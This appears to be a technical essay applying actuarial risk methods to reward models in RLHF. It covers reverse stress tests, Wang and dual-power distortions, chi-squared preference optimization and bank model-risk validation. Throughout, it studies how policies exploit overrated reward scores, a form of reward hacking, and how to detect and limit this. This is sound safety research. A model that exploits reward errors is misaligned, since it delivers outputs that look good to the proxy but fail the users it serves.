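| 1% to 5% | 0.041 | 1.65β |
| 1% to 50% | 1.61 | 4.60β |
| 0.1% to 5% | 0.148 | 3.96β |
| 0.01% to 5% | 0.262 | 6.27β |

Making a failure a hundred times rarer raises the error needed to reach 5% less than fourfold, from 1.65β to 6.27β.

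The result also gives a guarantee when the errors on each prompt differ by at most 1.65β between the most overrated and most underrated responses. The odds of failure on each prompt then grow by a factor of at most 5.21, and the overall failure rate stays at or below 5%, even if some prompts start with higher rates than others.

A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. A limit of 0.5 nats from the 1% policy allows a policy that fails 22% of the time, and a limit of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, allows one that always fails. The limits that Aouad and colleagues derive from the amount of preference data are larger still, at about 7 to 13 nats. These limits apply to distance from the reference policy, so if the reference policy fails 1% of the time, they do not rule out any failure rate.

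The least-changed policy differs from the original only where the next token affects the chance of failure. It multiplies each token's probability by

(1 + 4.21 × chance of failure after the token) / (1 + 4.21 × chance of failure before it).

If the chance of failure is 1% before the token, a token that makes failure certain becomes 5 times as likely, and one that rules failure out becomes 4% less likely. Kroell and colleagues derive the insurance counterpart for claims that arrive at random over a year. The rate and size distribution of claims are constant in the original model, but in the stressed model both depend on the time of year and the total claimed so far.

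### Running the test on stored responses

The developer can study the 5% policy without training it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 stored responses from the current policy fail. The developer gives the failures a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 0.96, then recalculates the frequency of any feature.

Suppose 1,000 of the responses recommend a medication dose, including 60 of the failures. Under the new weights, the share that recommend a dose rises from 10% to 12.0%, and the sensitivity score is 0.56. If 3,000 responses are longer than 500 words, including 33 failures, their share rises only from 30% to 30.1%, for a score of 0.04. The test would then report

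- a smallest KL divergence of 0.041 nats, with a range of about 0.034 to 0.051 because 100 failures do not determine the failure rate exactly
- a critical reward error of 1.65β
- dose recommendations as the feature to investigate.

The developer could next have experts score responses that recommend doses and compare their scores with the reward model's. As in the insurance example, dose recommendations may accompany failures without causing them.

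These calculations need an adjustment when failure rates differ between prompts. Reweighting all responses together makes prompts with many failures more common, but training changes only the responses, not what users ask. The developer should therefore keep each prompt's total weight fixed and apply the same tilt within each prompt. Suppose a tenth of prompts have a failure rate of 10% and the rest never lead to failures. Raising the overall rate to 5% then requires a rate of 50% on the risky prompts, which takes 0.051 nats and a reward error of 2.20β. If all failures came from 2% of prompts, no reweighting within prompts could raise the overall rate to 5%.

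### Failures missing from the sample

Reweighting cannot create new scenarios, so it cannot raise an average loss above the largest simulated loss. When Pesenti, Bettini and colleagues tried to use the SWIM package to raise an average loss to 300, it returned an error because the largest simulated value was 273.

A developer gets a similarly clear warning if the sample contains no failures, which happens in 90% of samples of 1,000 responses when the failure rate is 0.01%. But there is no warning if the sample contains some kinds of failure and not others. Suppose the 100 failures in the example are all of familiar kinds, and the sample happens to include none of another kind that occurs once in 10,000 responses. If the reward model scores that kind 10β too high, those failures will make up 69% of responses after training. The reverse test would have given a critical error of 1.65β for the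 familiar failures and would not have covered the missing kind.

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to run a full reverse stress test on a language model's policy. The closest is *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, in which Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate rare failure rates but do not look for the smallest harmful change. They compare a model's token probabilities before and after safety fine-tuning, then reverse the change and push it further until failures become common. From about 1,000 labelled responses from this amplified model, they estimate how often the original models fail. They also cite work by McAllister Dorman and colleagues (2026) that tilts whole responses toward rare behaviours, which is closer to sampling from a stressed policy.

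They tried two estimates, one that reweights the amplified failures and one that extrapolates the trend in the failure rate. On 12 tests of longer code, they checked what share of the original model's failures also appeared among the amplified ones. In every test where at least 90% did, the reweighted estimate was within 40% of the directly measured rate. In one test where none did, it was 1.3% of the measured rate, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 2%. The interval was narrow because it came from resampling the same responses, which cannot account for failures that are not among them. The extrapolated estimate was 1.31 times the measured rate in that test, but it was five times too high in another where reweighting worked well. All 41 tests used versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, and in 37 of them the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the measured rate.

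### What the distance means for text

The figure of 0.041 nats applies only if the mix of responses stays the same within both the failing and the passing group. Reichherzer and colleagues write the full KL divergence as a term for the change in failure rate plus a term for changes within each group, so 0.041 is a minimum. If only a tenth of the failures are overrated and they cause the whole increase, reaching a 5% failure rate takes 0.114 nats and an error of 3.76β.

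Conversely, a large KL divergence can be harmless. If a policy opens half its answers with a certain greeting and training makes it do so every time, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This is 17 times the divergence needed to reach a 5% failure rate, even if no answer becomes less safe.

Measuring the divergence at a single token does not solve the problem, because the result depends on the generation settings. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) compares two fine-tuned models with their common base model. When the models reply without a reasoning stage, their divergences at the first token are 1.35 and 2.44, a ratio of 1.8. Under the default settings, where the base model almost always begins its reasoning at the first token, the divergences there are 0.0064 and 0.95, a ratio of 149.

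KL divergence can still be a useful guide for a narrow task. Reichherzer and colleagues trained six variants of one model on the same short coding problem, three toward the secure answer and three toward the insecure one. When they changed the strength of each variant's training effect, the failure rate followed roughly the same curve against KL divergence over four orders of magnitude. They used a single prompt and one type of failure, which left little room for unrelated changes.

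Deciding which changes are plausible is harder. In insurance, a small KL divergence means that the data can barely distinguish the two models. If an alternative model is 0.041 nats from the current one and is correct, each year of data adds an average of 0.041 to the log odds in its favour. After 20 years, the odds have typically shifted by a factor of only 2.3, so the insurer cannot rule the alternative out. A developer, by contrast, can easily distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 5% one by labelling 1,000 responses. The developer remains uncertain about how further training or a revised reward would change the policy, and the divergence does not measure how likely a given change is.

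The critical reward error is easier to judge, because experts can score failing and passing responses to the same prompts, and the developer can check whether the reward model overrates the failures by as much as 1.65β.

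## Alternatives to exponential weights

If a stress test shows that a reward model overrates failures by more than a developer can accept, the developer can correct the scores or make the policy less sensitive to them. Exponential weights magnify large score errors the most. Actuaries had the same problem with very large claims, and several of their remedies have close counterparts in alignment. Most of these remedies limit an outcome's weight, which is its new probability divided by its base probability.

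### Caps on losses and scores

If an insurance policy pays at most b, the weight exp(hx) lies between 1 and exp(hb), so tilting cannot change the odds between two claims by more than a factor of exp(hb). For a limit of €2,000 and h = ln 2 per thousand euros, that factor is 4. Clipping rewards to a range of width b gives the same bound on the odds, with h = 1/β, but the bound is useful only if hb is small. With a range of width 2, the largest possible factor is 7.4 at β = 1 but about 485 million at β = 0.1.

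Clipping still reduces the effect of extreme errors. The one-in-a-million output in the section on heavy tails, which scored 30, received more than half of the tilted probability once h passed about 0.46. If the developer clips scores at 3, this happens only once h passes about 4.6.

A policy limit leaves the excess loss with the customer or a reinsurer, who still has to account for it. Clipping a reward removes any differences above the cap, including those between good and excellent responses.

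A saturating transform flattens high scores gradually. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward r with ln p, where p = 1/(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))) and r_ref is the reward of a response that is good enough for the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, p is the probability that an annotator prefers the response to the good-enough one. Tilting then multiplies the response's base probability by p^h, apart from the normalizing constant. Since p is 1/2 for the good-enough response and never more than 1, tilting can raise a response's probability relative to the good-enough one by at most a factor of 2^h.

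Suppose annotators would prefer response A to the good-enough response 99% of the time, and response B to it 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of B against A by 10, while the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01. The transform has no lower limit, so the policy still strongly avoids poor responses.

For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards on each prompt. Models trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons than models trained on the raw reward at every KL divergence tested. They also relied less on two patterns that the reward models scored highly, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The transform did worse than the raw reward when all prompts shared one r_ref. The reward's level on each prompt is arbitrary and no longer cancels once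 there is a cap, so a single cap can be too low for some prompts and too high for others.

A later transform slows the growth of high scores without capping them. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) replaces harmlessness rewards above zero with ln(1 + r) and doubles those below zero. High scores then get weights proportional to (1 + r)^h instead of e^(hr). With these weights, the normalizing constant is finite for lognormal rewards at any h. For Pareto rewards, whose chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−a), it is finite as long as h is below a.

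A judge model compared the resulting version of Gemma 2B with one trained on untransformed rewards. Excluding ties, the judge chose the version trained on transformed rewards 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. These results are weak evidence for flattening high scores, because removing the logarithm made harmlessness only slightly worse and helpfulness slightly better. Removing the doubled penalty on low scores severely reduced helpfulness.

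### Weights that depend on rank

An actuary can weight claims by rank instead of capping the large ones. Let S(x) be the probability that a claim exceeds x. The area under S is the expected claim, because a thin layer of cover at height x pays out with probability S(x). Shaun Wang's *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density* (1996) replaces S(x) with g(S(x)) and takes the area under the new curve as the premium. The function g, called a distortion, is increasing and concave, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. A claim with a probability s of being exceeded gets the weight g′(s), which depends only on the claim's rank.

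Premiums of this kind scale with the loss, never fall when losses rise, and add up across layers of cover. The Esscher premium lacks all three properties. *Equilibrium Pricing Transforms* (Wang, 2003) gives an example with equally likely claims of 0, 1 and 2. At h = 0.4, the Esscher premium is 1.26 for the whole risk but a total of 1.18 for two policies that cover the first and second units separately.

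The best-known distortion in this family is the Wang transform,

S*(x) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) + λ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and λ is the strength. For a normal loss with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Φ⁻¹(S(x)) = (μ − x)/σ. Adding λ gives (μ + λσ − x)/σ, so the new distribution is normal with mean μ + λσ and the same variance. An exponential tilt moves the mean to μ + hσ². The two therefore agree exactly when λ = hσ.

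For a fixed λ, the loading is a multiple of the standard deviation, while for a fixed h it is a multiple of the variance. On the earlier pair of prompts, whose rewards had standard deviations of 1 and 3, a tilt of strength 1 produced KL divergences of 0.5 and 4.5. The Wang transform with λ = 1 produces 0.5 on both, because its KL divergence is λ²/2 for any continuous distribution.

The heavy-tailed standard lognormal distribution has a mean of 1.65. Its Esscher premium is infinite, but its Wang premium at λ = 0.5 is 2.72. The Wang premium is also monotone, whereas the Esscher premium can fall when losses increase. When equally likely losses of 0, 0 and 3 become 0, 1 and 3, the Esscher premium at h = 1 falls from 2.73 to 2.65, while the Wang premium at λ = 1 rises from 2.15 to 2.35.

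Wang derived this transform from the market model that Bühlmann had used to derive the Esscher premium. He assumed that the market's total loss is normal and that its correlation with each claim has a particular normal form. He also proved that many distortions are exponential tilts whose score depends on the claim's rank u, the share of claims below it. The weight is exp(h × score) divided by its average over all ranks from 0 to 1.

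| Score given to rank u | Resulting distortion | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Φ⁻¹(u) | Wang transform | Unlimited |
| −ln(1 − u) | Proportional hazards, S^(1−h), for h below 1 | Unlimited |
| u | Exponential distortion | h/(1 − exp(−h)) |
| ln u | Dual-power, 1 − (1 − S)^(1+h) | 1 + h |

### Best-of-n as an insurance premium

Best-of-n gives the dual-power distortion. The highest of n independent scores exceeds x unless all n fail to, which has probability (1 − S(x))^n. The selected response's score therefore exceeds x with probability

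1 − (1 − S(x))^n.

Differentiating with respect to S gives a weight of n(1 − S)^(n−1), which is at most n. For the policy that pays €0, €1,000 or €2,000, the dual-power premium with n = 2 is €700, which matches the average reward of 0.70 for best-of-2 in the first section.

This weight cannot exceed n, however heavy the tail. In exchange, the rule ignores how much better one response is than another.

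Wang considered a bounded weight a drawback. Under the dual-power distortion, the premium for a layer of cover is at most n times its expected loss, so it approaches zero for layers that almost never pay out. In practice, reinsurers charge a minimum price per unit of cover even for such layers.

Wang compared distortions on two risks, each with a mean of 1. One pays 4 with probability one quarter, and the other has a Pareto distribution with infinite variance. He set each distortion's strength so that the premium for the first risk was 1.3. The premium for the Pareto risk was then 1.27 under the dual-power distortion and 1.61 under proportional hazards. He preferred proportional hazards because its weights have no upper limit.

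An insurer has good reason to want unbounded weights, since its largest losses are usually real. In alignment, the highest proxy rewards may be errors, and if they are, a bound on the weights protects the developer from overweighting them.

### Rewards converted to quantiles

A developer can get rank-based weights from ordinary RLHF by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this reward calibration in *InfAlign*. It preserves the order of the responses, and any increasing transformation of the original reward leaves the quantiles unchanged.

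The average quantile of a policy's responses is its win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the reward model. KL-regularized training on quantiles therefore maximizes the win rate minus the KL penalty. If scores are continuous, the optimal policy is the exponential distortion in the table. Its maximum weight falls from 100 to 11 as the KL coefficient rises from 0.01 to 0.09, the range used in the experiments. Training on the logarithm of the quantile gives the dual-power distortion, so the exact optimum at β = 1/3 has the same distribution as best-of-4.

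Balashankar and colleagues estimated each quantile from 100 reference responses per prompt. With 95% probability, every estimate for a prompt is within 0.136 of the true quantile. The estimates are too coarse to separate the very best responses, since any response that beats all 100 gets a score of 1, whether it belongs in the top 1% or the top 0.01%. Like standardizing rewards within each prompt, calibration also discards information about how widely the responses vary in quality.

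In tests with PaLM-2 models, training on plain quantiles gave higher win rates than existing methods at the same KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same win rates on summarization. A larger model judged the responses.

Balashankar and colleagues then considered the case where developers also use best-of-n after training. They trained on exp(10u) instead of the quantile u, which emphasizes the highest ranks much more. Compared with the best existing method, this raised the win rate under best-of-4 by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summarization. For harmlessness, they assumed an attacker who picks the worst of four responses, used a transform that emphasizes the lowest ranks, and gained up to 5%. The judge agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time, which makes these gains less certain.

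### Weights that rise linearly with the score

Changing the penalty also changes the weights. If w is an outcome's weight, the chi-squared divergence is half the average of (w − 1)² under the base distribution. (Some definitions omit the half.) To maximize the average reward minus β times this divergence, set the derivative with respect to each weight equal to a common constant. This gives

w = 1 + (r − average r)/β,

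provided that no weight is negative. If the formula gives negative weights, the optimal policy sets them to zero and adjusts the constant so that the probabilities sum to one.

In the three-response example, linear weights with β = 1.1 give an average reward of 0.8, the same as the exponential tilt. The linear probabilities are 0.445, 0.309 and 0.245, compared with 0.467, 0.267 and 0.267 for the exponential tilt, so the linear weights put less probability on the highest-scoring response.

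If all the weights are positive, the average score rises by exactly its variance divided by β. The new average follows an old actuarial rule that sets the premium at the expected claim plus a multiple of the variance. Gerber objected that such a premium can exceed every possible claim, but this happens only when some weights are negative, and setting those weights to zero prevents it.

The chi-squared divergence also simplifies the reverse stress tests in the previous section, for which Makam and colleagues studied alternatives to KL. Suppose an actuary wants the smallest chi-squared change that raises the average loss from μ to b. The weights are 1 + (b − μ)(x − μ)/σ², and the mean of any input changes by

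(b − μ) × Cov(input, loss)/σ².

The fraction in this formula is the slope from an ordinary linear regression of the input on the loss. As long as the weights stay positive, the actuary can measure sensitivities without exponentials.

No distribution within a chi-squared divergence of D can raise the average by more than σ√(2D). This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the gain is the covariance between the weight and the loss. The bound requires only a finite variance, whereas the corresponding bound for KL divergence required a normal or sub-Gaussian score. The unlimited Pareto claim from the section on heavy tails has a mean of €400 and a standard deviation of €693. Its mean can rise to at most €539 within a chi-squared divergence of 0.02, but it can be infinite within a KL ball of any size.

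This limit can understate risk. A chi-squared ball around a lognormal model excludes every model with a power-law tail, even though limited data may not rule such models out. Kruse and colleagues therefore proposed a family of divergences between KL and chi-squared.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

The same inequality explains the use of chi-squared in alignment. Under a new policy, the average size of the reward errors is at most the root-mean-square error on reference samples times the square root of the average of w². A chi-squared penalty limits the average of w², and therefore how much errors can grow as the policy moves. In the earlier example of a judge that overrates 1% of outputs, the root-mean-square error was 0.2. At h = 5, the average of w² is 36, so the bound is 1.2, almost exactly the actual average error.

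Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built this penalty into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. Their method, χPO, penalizes the chi-squared and KL divergences together. The KL term keeps every weight positive, which DPO's formula requires. At the optimum,

w + ln w = (r − c)/β,

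where c makes the probabilities sum to one. At least one weight must be 1 or less, so if rewards span a range R, the largest weight is at most 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, this limit is 21, compared with exp(20), or about 485 million, for KL alone.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which the lower limit matters. The reference policy gives a safe response (worth 0.5) half the time, each of two rare responses (one worth 1, the other 0) 0.5% of the time, and a worthless response otherwise. A set of 100 comparisons has a 13% chance of containing neither rare response, and the fitted reward may then have their values reversed.

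At β = 0.1, exponential weights would give the rare response, which is overrated and worthless, 60% of the probability. The average true reward would be 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.255. χPO gives that response only 3% and achieves 0.47, because it shifts most of the probability to the safe response.

Their experiment trained a Pythia model with one billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline.

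| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is smaller than the standard errors. The clear advantage of χPO is that it tolerates a weak penalty or long training, partly because the same β keeps it closer to the reference policy. Later research, such as *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), considers the wider family of f-divergences, which includes both KL and chi-squared.

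### Tempering the base distribution

A developer can also change the base distribution before tilting it. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study policies of the form

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α exp(h r(y)).

(They write β for h.) Setting α = 1 gives the usual tilt. A larger α concentrates the policy on responses that are already likely under the reference policy. If π_ref is replaced by a normal density with variance σ², and the score is the normal variable itself, tempering divides the variance by α, so the tilt moves the mean by hσ²/α.

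The closest actuarial method is the proportional hazards transform, which raises the survival function S to a power below 1. For exponentially distributed claims, raising the density to the same power and rescaling gives the same result. Actuaries use the transform to make large claims more likely in the pricing distribution, while a developer who chooses α above 1 makes unusual responses rarer.

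Tempering does not cap the weights. A Pareto density raised to a power still has a power-law tail, so M(h) remains infinite. For language models, the effect of tempering depends on how probability is distributed among the other responses. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million output that scores 30, if all the remaining probability belongs to one other response, α = 2 doubles the strength at which the output takes over, from 0.46 to 0.92. If that probability is spread evenly over a million responses, tempering has no effect, because each of them is as unlikely as the overrated one. A high α can also discard good responses just because they are unusual.

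Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino therefore choose α and h using 200 examples with known correct answers. One experiment used multiple-choice science questions and a simulated reward whose accuracy the researchers could vary. The reference model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, was right 63.4% of the time when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. The combined policy generally did better than either the model or the reward alone. When the reward's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, the fitted h became negative, so the policy made high-reward answers less likely.

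The second experiment replaced the reward with a weighted pool of scores from four language models. Each score was the average log-probability per token that a model assigned to a solution. One model generated up to 200 solutions to each grade-school mathematics problem, and the pool selected among them.

| Model writing the solutions | Single sample | Strongest best-of-n baseline | Sampling from the pool | Highest pooled score |
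|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement over a single sample came from choosing among many solutions, which best-of-n also does. Picking the highest pooled score beat the strongest best-of-n baseline by at most about three percentage points, and did not beat it when Phi-3.5-mini wrote the solutions. Fitting the weights added about 5 to 10 points of accuracy for the three weaker models and nothing for Phi-3.5-mini. With all four weights fixed at 1, the pool's accuracy was 55.5%, 56.0%, 71.6% and 84.3%, in the order of the table.

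### When the highest scores are wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that limiting the weights does not make the selected outputs good. If no weight exceeds c, outputs that make up a fraction p of the reference policy's responses can make up at most cp of the new policy's. This guarantee is useful for very rare errors, but with a limit of 100, errors that affect 1% of the reference policy's responses could affect all of the new policy's.

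The misleading judge described earlier gives a reward of +1 to the 1% of outputs that deserve −1 and scores the rest correctly at 0. The table shows the share of bad outputs at three settings. The column headings are values of h for the first two methods, 1/β for chi-squared and n for best-of-n.

| Method | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt on the reward | 60% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Exponential tilt on quantiles | 11% | 60% | 100% |
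| Chi-squared penalty | 6% | 11% | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 5% | 10% | 63% |

The alternatives do less damage at moderate settings, but every policy in the table is worse than the reference policy. Any rule that gives higher scores more weight will raise the share of bad outputs here, because the only outputs that score above the rest are overrated. The columns also represent different amounts of optimization. Much of the alternatives' advantage comes from staying closer to the reference policy, which a developer could also achieve with a larger β.

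Limiting the weights also slows real improvement. If the one-in-a-million output is excellent, best-of-n with n = 100 still selects it at most once in 10,000 attempts. Ranking does not filter out errors either. Yano and colleagues found that best-of-n can get worse as n grows when the scores of incorrect answers vary more than those of correct answers, and under heavy-tailed error the highest-ranked responses can be no better than average.

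A bounded weight helps most when the reference policy offers a well-tested alternative, like the safe response in Huang and colleagues' example. Otherwise the developer needs information from outside the proxy. The 200 correct answers in the tempering experiments provided this and even allowed the method to reverse a misleading reward. But 200 labels may not be enough to detect rarer errors. In the misleading judge's example, a sample of 200 reference outputs has a 13% chance of containing no bad ones, and the labels would then give no reason to reduce h.

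## Model-risk management applied to reward models

Limiting the weights reduces the damage a wrong score can do, but it does not help a developer detect the error. Banks and insurers have the same problem with the models behind their loans, prices and reserves. Over several decades they have developed a routine, which their supervisors call model-risk management, for finding errors before they become expensive.

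### What supervisors mean by model risk

The standard account of model-risk management is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. The guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical or similar theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A reward model fits that definition because it takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs.

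For reward models, misuse matters as much as error. SR 11-7 warns that a sound and accurate model can still carry high risk if a bank applies it outside the setting it was built for. Developers usually fit a reward model to responses close to the reference policy's, but then use it to steer the policy toward responses that the annotators never saw. Under SR 11-7, this is a new use that needs its own validation, even if the reward model passed every test for the original use.

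Actuaries work under similar rules. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* (2019) applies to US actuaries who build, choose, use or review models on which others materially rely, including models built by others. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council's Technical Actuarial Standard 100 requires models to be fit for purpose, with enough controls and testing for users to rely on the results. Under Solvency II, the EU's insurance regime since 2016, insurers may calculate their required capital with an internal model if their supervisor approves it. They must then validate the model regularly, including by testing its results against experience.

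### The position in 2026

On April 17, 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps most of the old principles, but the agencies will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. They may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also defines model risk more narrowly, as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. The older definition suits reward models better, because most of the harm from a bad one falls on users.

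A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a coming request for information on banks' use of such systems. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves.

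The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners, closed part of the gap on November 4. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework has sixteen components, and its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. Uses with higher consequences may warrant more independent validation, tighter limits on autonomy and more direct human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, and the OCC gives the example that a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

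According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some principles of model-risk management may be instructive for the systems the framework covers, but a bank may adjust the scope, frequency and independence of validation. Relevant factors include how quickly the system changes, whether it gives the same answer twice, and how far the bank depends on a vendor's continually updated model. The range and independence of testing may also depend on how material the use is. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. The OCC groups testing with internal audit and independent challenge under "assurance", meaning evidence that the controls still work.

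None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework is a resource for examiners and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. AI developers are not banks, so a developer who borrows these practices does so voluntarily and can use the stricter 2011 version where it fits better.

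One idea from November, classifying a model by the consequences of its failure, is worth applying unchanged to reward models. Under this classification, a reward model inherits the risk of every policy trained on it, even though it takes no actions and looks harmless on its own. A small reward model used to train an agent that can move money therefore belongs in the highest class.

### An inventory and a stated range of use

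A model inventory lists every model a firm uses or is developing, with enough detail to judge the risk of each model and of all of them together. The Federal Reserve asks firms to assess the combined risk because models that share data, assumptions or methods can fail at the same time.

An entry for a reward model would need to record the base model, the preference data, the instructions given to annotators, the policies trained against it, and the β and reference policy used for each. It is easy to lose track of which reward models share a base model or preference data. If five products use reward models fine-tuned from one base model on the same set of comparisons, a bias toward flattery in those comparisons affects all five. If the developer reset the reference policy between rounds, the entry should also give the accumulated tilt, not just the strength of the latest round.

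The Actuarial Standards Board requires an actuary to understand the question a model is meant to answer and, when building a model, to confirm that it can answer that question. For a reward model, "scores helpfulness" is too vague a statement of purpose. A usable one would specify the kinds of prompt, the languages, the length of response and the largest KL divergence from a named reference policy at which the developer has checked the scores. This checked range is the evidence for setting the KL budget, which limits how far training may go. When training reaches the end of the checked range, the developer has to collect more labels or stop.

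### Validation by people who did not build the model

SR 11-7 centers on what the Federal Reserve and OCC called "effective challenge", critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should generally not have built the model, should not use it, and should have no stake in its passing. They also need explicit authority to dispute the developers' work. In 2026 the Federal Reserve kept the term and still asked for enough independence to be objective, but added that the quality of validation depends more on its rigor than on organizational structure.

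Independent validation of a reward model requires more than separate staff. If the validators use the same prompts, annotators and written instructions as the builders, they will repeat the builders' mistakes. They should choose their own prompts, draw their own outputs from the trained policy, and brief their own annotators. The evidence of their influence is a record of cases in which their findings changed a reward model or stopped a training run. If that record is empty after two years, it is more likely that the validators lack influence than that the reward models were excellent.

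Validators would first review the design, asking whether the Bradley–Terry assumption is reasonable for annotators who disagree with one another and whether the comparisons resemble the responses that training will produce. They would then test sensitivity by rewording a response without changing its meaning and checking how much the score moves. The Federal Reserve and OCC regarded a large change in output after a small change in input as a sign of instability. The tolerance has to be set in units of β, because at β = 0.1 a score increase of only 0.1 multiplies the response's odds by 2.7.

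### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Developers commonly report a reward model's accuracy on comparisons held out from its training data. The Federal Reserve and OCC considered such tests important but no substitute for back-testing, in which a bank compares forecasts with later outcomes, over a period not used to build the model. For a reward model, those outcomes come after training has changed the policy, so a back-test needs new human labels on the trained policy's responses.

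Suppose a developer saves the policy at three points during training. At each point, annotators compare 400 of its responses with the reference policy's responses to the same prompts. For each pair, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the reward model's scores into a predicted chance that the policy's response wins. The average of these chances is a forecast of the policy's win rate, which the annotators' choices can show to be wrong.

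| KL from the reference | Predicted win rate | 95% range for 400 comparisons | Win rate with fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 70% | 65.5% to 74.5% | 69% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 76.1% to 83.9% | 78% |
| 10 nats | 88% | 84.8% to 91.2% | 71% |

In this invented case, the labels support the reward model up to 5 nats. At 10 nats the policy still beats the reference, but it is worse than it was at 5 nats, even though its reward-model score is higher. The developer could test more checkpoints to find where the scores stop being reliable, and until then should treat 5 nats as the limit. Comparisons with the reference policy are essential, because pairs from the trained policy alone would not reveal a fault common to all its responses.

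Win rates are a poor measure of rare failures because a sample of 400 can easily miss them. If the sample contains none, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.75%. Back-testing for rare failures needs a different sample, weighted toward outputs that the score may overrate, as in envelope sampling. The critical score error from a reverse stress test can then serve as the pass mark.

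Two more checks in SR 11-7 would carry over to reward models with little extra work. When a bank revises a model, it should run the old and new versions in parallel and compare both with actual outcomes. A developer can do the same with two reward models, provided it compares the resulting policies at equal KL divergence. Banks should also study overrides, cases where staff ignore or reverse a model's output. If reviewers or filters often reject responses that the reward model scores highly, the developer already has a collection of the reward model's errors.

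SR 11-7 called for a model review at least once a year, and the 2026 guidance sets no fixed interval. A fixed schedule doesn't suit a reward model, because a training run can take the policy out of the checked range in days. It would make more sense to repeat the back-test each time the KL divergence grows by a few nats, and whenever the prompts change.

### Challenger models and margins

Another routine check is to compare the model with a second one, which many banks call a challenger. The Actuarial Standards Board lists this among the ways to validate output. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to investigate any disagreement, but warned that close agreement can give false comfort.

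The warning applies especially to reward models, because their errors tend to be correlated. A useful challenger would have a different base model and different preference data. Validators would need to measure the correlation between the two models' errors, using human labels on high-scoring responses from the trained policy. Responses on which the models disagree most are good candidates for expert labels.

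Margins are deliberate adjustments for known weaknesses. Actuaries have used them for as long as they have set premiums, but rules for them are hard to write. Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56 dropped its draft section on margins because the guidance was not clear enough, and noted that margins are right for some purposes and wrong for others. The Federal Reserve and OCC accepted conservatism but asked banks to define and measure it. They pointed out that an extreme value from an estimated distribution is not cautious if the estimate is wrong. Taking the lowest score in a reward-model ensemble has this weakness when all the members overrate the same response.

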